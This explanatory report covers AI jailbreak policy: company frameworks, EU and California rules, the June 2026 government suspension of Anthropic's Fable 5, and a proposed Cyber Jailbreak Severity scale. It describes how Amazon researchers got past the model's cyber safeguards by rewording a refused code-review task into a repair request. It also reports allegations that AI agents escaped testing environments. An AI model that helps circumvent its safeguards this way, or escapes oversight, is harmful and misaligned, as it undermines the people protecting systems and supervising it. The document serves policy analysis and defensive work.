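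The independent assessor SaferAI rated the companies' policies poorly even when Anthropic still had its unconditional gate. In July 2025, it scored how well each company manages risk and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Even the best score counted as weak. The ratings predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's decision on Astra, so they are a poor guide to how the companies compare today.

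### European rules

European law comes closest to requiring models to resist jailbreaks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them against adversaries, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify how robust safeguards must be, but companies that sign the safety chapter of the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure. The code gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure.

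The signatories also have to define in advance what level of risk is acceptable and must not proceed if a model exceeds it. In effect, they can't deploy a model if too much risk remains after safeguards. But each company proposes its own limit, so the code has the same gap as the companies' policies.

Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to comply with the Act and can't use the code to show that it does.

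The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require a company to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is the first outside body that can decide a company's safeguards are not good enough. It doesn't approve models in advance, so a company can decide for itself to release one and defend the decision later.

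OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for these rules and California's. It covers models deployed externally and some internal uses where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI (2026) said in its May announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise says it will use separate documents where legal requirements differ from its scaling policy.

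### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it sets no standard for safeguards. Its full requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their frameworks must include how they decide whether safeguards are adequate. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

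The duty to follow a published framework could make voluntary conditions on release enforceable. For example, the state could penalise a company that published a promise not to release any model for which red-teamers had found a universal jailbreak, and then released one anyway. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A breach of "sufficiently minimize" is much harder to prove than a breach of "fewer than one in 20". A company can use a separate compliance document to keep its more ambitious commitments out of the text that the state can enforce, though the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

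California is also trying to impose safeguards through the courts. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the case concerns at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped from testing environments, and that the state wants a court order requiring safeguards. The allegations are about models under test, not customers' jailbreaks. But if the state wins, a court could judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, which SB 53 leaves to the developer.

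### Bills before Congress

No federal statute in force makes a model's release depend on how well it resists jailbreaks. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a gate because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on evaluation and the power to block a model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give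 them a financial reason to improve safeguards without specifying how robust those safeguards must be.

Requiring a regulator's approval before release would fill the largest gap in the current rules, because someone other than the developer would judge the safeguards. The regulator would decide how strict to be about jailbreaks. It would approve no models if it rejected every one that could be jailbroken, and accepting a company's own tests would add little to the present system.

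Lawmakers have also considered ways to stop a model after something goes wrong. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, mentions efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A power to shut down a model doesn't require robustness or disclosure. It could limit the damage from a jailbreak that got past every other safeguard, but only if the government could tell a serious jailbreak from a minor one before acting.

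## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic take its two newest models offline after learning of a jailbreak. No federal statute dealt with jailbreaks, so the government used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order was a recall rather than a condition on release, because the public had already been using Claude Fable 5 for three days.

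### From launch to return

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the US government about the Fable 5 launch several times and the government had not objected. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government had also helped test the safeguards. Together, the government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had tried to break them for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

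*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to a phone call. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards the week the model launched and promptly told Anthropic. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call meant to be about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

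| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. Eastern time | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for all users |
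| 14 to 16 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington, but the talks end without agreement |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order required Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national could use either model. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national inside the United States access to a technology counts as exporting it, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

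There are conflicting accounts of that Friday. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Either way, 90 minutes was enough time to switch off a model but not to repair its safeguards, and Anthropic announced the repair 18 days later.

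### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her description. The researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but it produced repairs when they reworded the task. They then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. An attacker could use the same process to find flaws, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

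On 12 June, Anthropic described the results as a small number of minor, already known flaws. Its later account adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic lists exploit writing among the tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so the safeguards seem to have failed at least once. Anthropic nevertheless calls the behaviour a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

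Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic said in its June statement that other public models could find the flaws without a jailbreak.

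Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained using code with known flaws, so it doesn't establish whether the same wording would have led Fable 5 to find much harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but an official who had just heard about the jailbreak could reasonably have wanted someone else to check.

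If Anthropic is right that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, neither the suspension nor the repair kept much from attackers. Opus 4.8 remained available throughout the suspension. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic then passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong about the reported technique, but the classifier does weaken the model for defenders because it also flags more harmless coding requests.

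### The accounts of the government, Amazon and outside critics

The administration explained the order mostly through unnamed officials and posts by David Sacks, a White House adviser. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, Sacks wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had issued the order reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. This complaint is about Anthropic's response and could be fair even if the jailbreak was minor.

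The Executive Brief also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence supported this. If it was true, officials had a much better reason to hurry, though the group would still have gained only what the jailbreak could unlock.

Amazon has said little. A spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. That concern was broader than the action that followed. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials before the order, so Amazon was not the only one to raise concerns.

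The government may also have had reasons unrelated to the jailbreak. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. It had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch. The order may therefore not have been a considered judgement on how robust a model must be.

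Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. They also wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which contradicts Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Their case doesn't depend on that point, because Amazon's technique apparently unlocked only abilities that other models share. But these critics weren't entirely disinterested, because many worked in the field that the order affected and one of them, Moussouris, had reviewed the report for Anthropic.

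Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". In his view, Congress never designed the powers behind it for publicly accessible AI systems, especially when users only send requests to a model and receive answers.

### Which standard the order implied

The order gave no details of the security concern, so people have had to infer its standard from what officials said. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which is the strictest of the five standards. Under Sacks's more lenient version, a developer could keep its model on sale by fixing each serious jailbreak once it learned of it.

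Fable 5 compares with the five standards as follows:

| Standard | When the order came | After its return |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak exists | Failed, because Amazon had found one | Failed, because Anthropic still expected people to find more |
| No universal jailbreak found | Met, after thousands of hours of testing | Met in FAR.AI's July test |
| Cost of breaking the safeguards | No published price | Met for limits up to $14,200, FAR.AI's minimum estimate |
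| Residual risk | No published estimate | No published estimate |
| Marginal risk | Met for the reported jailbreak, if Anthropic's comparison is right; unclear for the model as a whole | Same |

The last row has two answers because a jailbreak may give an attacker nothing new even when the underlying model could give them a lot. Anthropic had concluded that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities unavailable elsewhere. In its June statement, Anthropic argued that the safeguards made the model's risks comparable to those of models already on sale. That may be true, but a test of one cyber jailbreak can't establish it.

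Anthropic wrote that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, "it would essentially halt all new model deployments". This is probably right if any jailbreak is enough for a recall. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Like the earlier impossibility results, the proof does not estimate how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find.

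Anthropic's claim is less convincing if the government meant a narrower rule. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. A rule limited to models above that bar would have left most of the industry alone, at least until other companies caught up. The government may not have applied even this rule consistently. The Decoder had described GPT-5.5 as a match for Claude Mythos in cyberattack tests, and the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Under Sacks's version, companies could keep releasing models if they fixed jailbreaks quickly enough, although nobody could reliably do that in 90 minutes.

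The government eventually let Fable 5 return, although it did not meet the strictest standard. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had judged inadequate when it issued the order.

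Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will assign staff to work with government testers and report significant jailbreaks quickly. These promises build on work connected with a June executive order on AI. They move more of the checking to before release, when a model could still be held back, but they don't give the government a formal veto.

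### How a recall differs from a gate

Suspending a model after release, unlike delaying its release, takes away something people may already rely on. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every internal tool, sales platform and automated process that might send requests to the suspended models. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 had to switch them to another model or stop offering them.

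The suspension also affected users who had little to do with the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards on Fable 5, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. If it had exempted those organisations from the start, they would not have lost access for two weeks.

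Nobody knows before a release which jailbreaks attackers will find, but a government considering a recall usually knows of a particular jailbreak and has to judge how much it changes the risk. The fictional company's model adds 0.02 expected catastrophes a year in normal use and 1 a year while anyone can use a universal jailbreak. An 18-day suspension would prevent about 0.05 expected catastrophes if a universal jailbreak were available (1 × 18/365), but only about 0.001 in normal use. If a newly reported jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the risk stays close to 0.02 a year, and someone who thought the model's benefits justified that risk at launch would have little reason to change their mind.

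The government could also have asked for less than full withdrawal. Anthropic might have sent all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while it worked on the repair and kept Fable 5 available for everything else. This would have worked poorly against a jailbreak that hid cybersecurity requests from every filter, but it might have been enough for a narrow one. Defenders would still have lost some help, but most other users, including writers and scientists, would have been unaffected.

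### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and they had no common way to measure it. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

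An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What gives a high score | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts | Other tools can already do the same |
| Breadth | How many different tasks or targets the technique works on | Many kinds of attack | A single software flaw |
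| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain depends on how much expertise in cyberattacks the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at using AI. If a jailbroken model gives many wrong answers and only an expert can pick out the right ones, the capability gain is lower, because the attacker still has to supply that expertise.

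The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Without this exception, a well-known jailbreak that anyone can repeat could get a serious rating because it scores highly for ease and discoverability, even if it reveals only what a search engine would.

The exception also makes the boundary between no gain and a small gain very important, because once an assessor decides that a jailbreak adds even a little, its scores on the other three axes count in full. Amazon's technique rates CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. It took little skill and soon became public, so it could rate considerably higher if officials were right that it gave attackers something extra. With the scale, both sides would have known what to argue about, but they would still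 have had to settle it.

The total sets a minimum. Assessors can raise the final level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- Nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, because it exploits a basic ability of the model.
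- It becomes much more dangerous in combination with other jailbreaks that remain open.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack as CJS-4, and a demonstration of a common database attack, taken from ordinary tutorials, as CJS-0.

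### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, software that many programs used to record their activity. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* explains that it let hackers run almost any code on an affected system, and that an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find this flaw before anyone else knew about it. The capability gain would have been very high, because no other tool could have found the flaw and it would have given the attacker a way into systems around the world. But the breadth score might have been zero if the jailbreak worked only on this one flaw, so the total could have understated the danger. An assessor could then have raised the level because the model had exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

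Today the same jailbreak, producing the same output, would rate CJS-0, because scanners already find the flaw and an attacker no longer needs the model for that.

A zero rating reflects only how much the jailbreak helps, not how dangerous Log4Shell is. Some computers may still run the old software, and an attacker could break into them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, still gives Log4Shell a 10. CrowdSec's *How to prioritise CVEs by real exploitation, beyond CVSS, EPSS and KEV* (2026), a security company's blog post, gives it only 3 on the company's own scale, which tracks what attackers are currently doing.

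Ratings can also fall because other AI models improve. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave prohibited help on 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, while the two best closed models did so on less than 1%. As open-weight models become more capable, they will provide more of the help that people can get from a closed model by jailbreaking it. A jailbreak rated CJS-3 at a model's launch could be rated CJS-0 a year later, even if the developer had never fixed it.

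This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it has the same weakness as other uses of marginal risk. Suppose one technique jailbreaks ten equally capable models. If each developer counts the other nine as existing tools, each can report no capability gain, and nobody has to act. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier scoring system, instead treats a jailbreak as more severe when it affects more models. The CJS scale could avoid the problem by counting only what other models do *without* a jailbreak. By that stricter test, Amazon's finding would still rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's June statement was accurate.

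### The Frontier Model Forum's version and the objections

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. An industry-wide system is more useful than one company's draft because a government could use it to compare jailbreaks of different companies' models.

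But the companies behind the scale would be grading their own products. The Frontier Model Forum lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its members. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it scores will lack credibility, and would prefer that an independent body run it, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The newsletter's author has an interest of his own, as a founding member of an OWASP project developing a rival scale. His worry about several incompatible scales is still reasonable. If Anthropic, the Forum and OWASP rated the same jailbreak differently, a government and a developer could each choose the rating they preferred.

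Another objection is that a score for a technique leaves out where people use the model. The same jailbreak might make a shop's chatbot write something rude and make an AI agent with access to a company's servers shut them down. The CJS scale measures what an attacker gains in general, so each organisation would still have to work out what the jailbreak could do to its own systems. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip this step, because most skipped it with CVSS.

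The history of CVSS also suggests that severity is a poor guide to urgency. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was about as effective as choosing at random. Many severe flaws are never exploited, while attackers constantly exploit some moderate ones. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS scores. According to CrowdSec, agencies now have 72 hours to fix the most dangerous flaws that attackers are exploiting on publicly exposed systems. The US government would need a good reason to judge jailbreaks by severity alone when it no longer judges software flaws that way.

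### Whether a severity score could decide a release or a recall

A severity score is limited as a rule for release because it applies only to jailbreaks somebody has found. A regulator could forbid the release of any model with an unrepaired jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above. This would improve on a ban that covered only universal jailbreaks, because it could also catch a narrow jailbreak that had exposed a critical software flaw. But a company that barely tested its model would pass easily, so the regulator would also have to set a minimum amount of testing and let outsiders do some of it.

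The CJS scale also covers only cyberattacks. A developer could meet a CJS condition and still sell a model that anyone could jailbreak for help with a biological weapon. Someone could build a similar scale for biology, but capability gain would be much harder to score. Anthropic could check Amazon's finding by giving the same code to eight other models, but nobody can safely test whether a jailbroken model's instructions would produce a dangerous virus.

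A severity score is better suited to recalls, because a recall decision usually concerns a known jailbreak and has to be made quickly. For example, a regulator could let a developer fix a CJS-1 jailbreak in its next routine update, require it to block the affected tasks within days for CJS-3, and order it to withdraw the model if a CJS-4 jailbreak had not been fixed by a set deadline. The regulator could shorten each deadline if there was evidence that attackers were already using the jailbreak. Anthropic has made a limited commitment of this kind. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

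The score could still understate the risk from some of the most dangerous attackers. If a well-funded group spends months developing a jailbreak and keeps it secret, the technique scores low for discoverability even though the group already has it. An assessor could raise the level, but only after learning of the group. A recall rule should therefore account for signs of actual misuse even when the score is low.

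Such a rule would also need a scorer whom both sides accept. A developer can count many existing tools as comparable and argue that the capability gain is zero, while a government that sets the score can raise it to get a recall. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers already dispute the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report and decide for themselves how quickly to update their safeguards. An independent assessor would need the prompts, the answers and access to the models used for comparison. Anthropic says that when it switched Fable 5 off in June 2026, the government had given it only verbal evidence.
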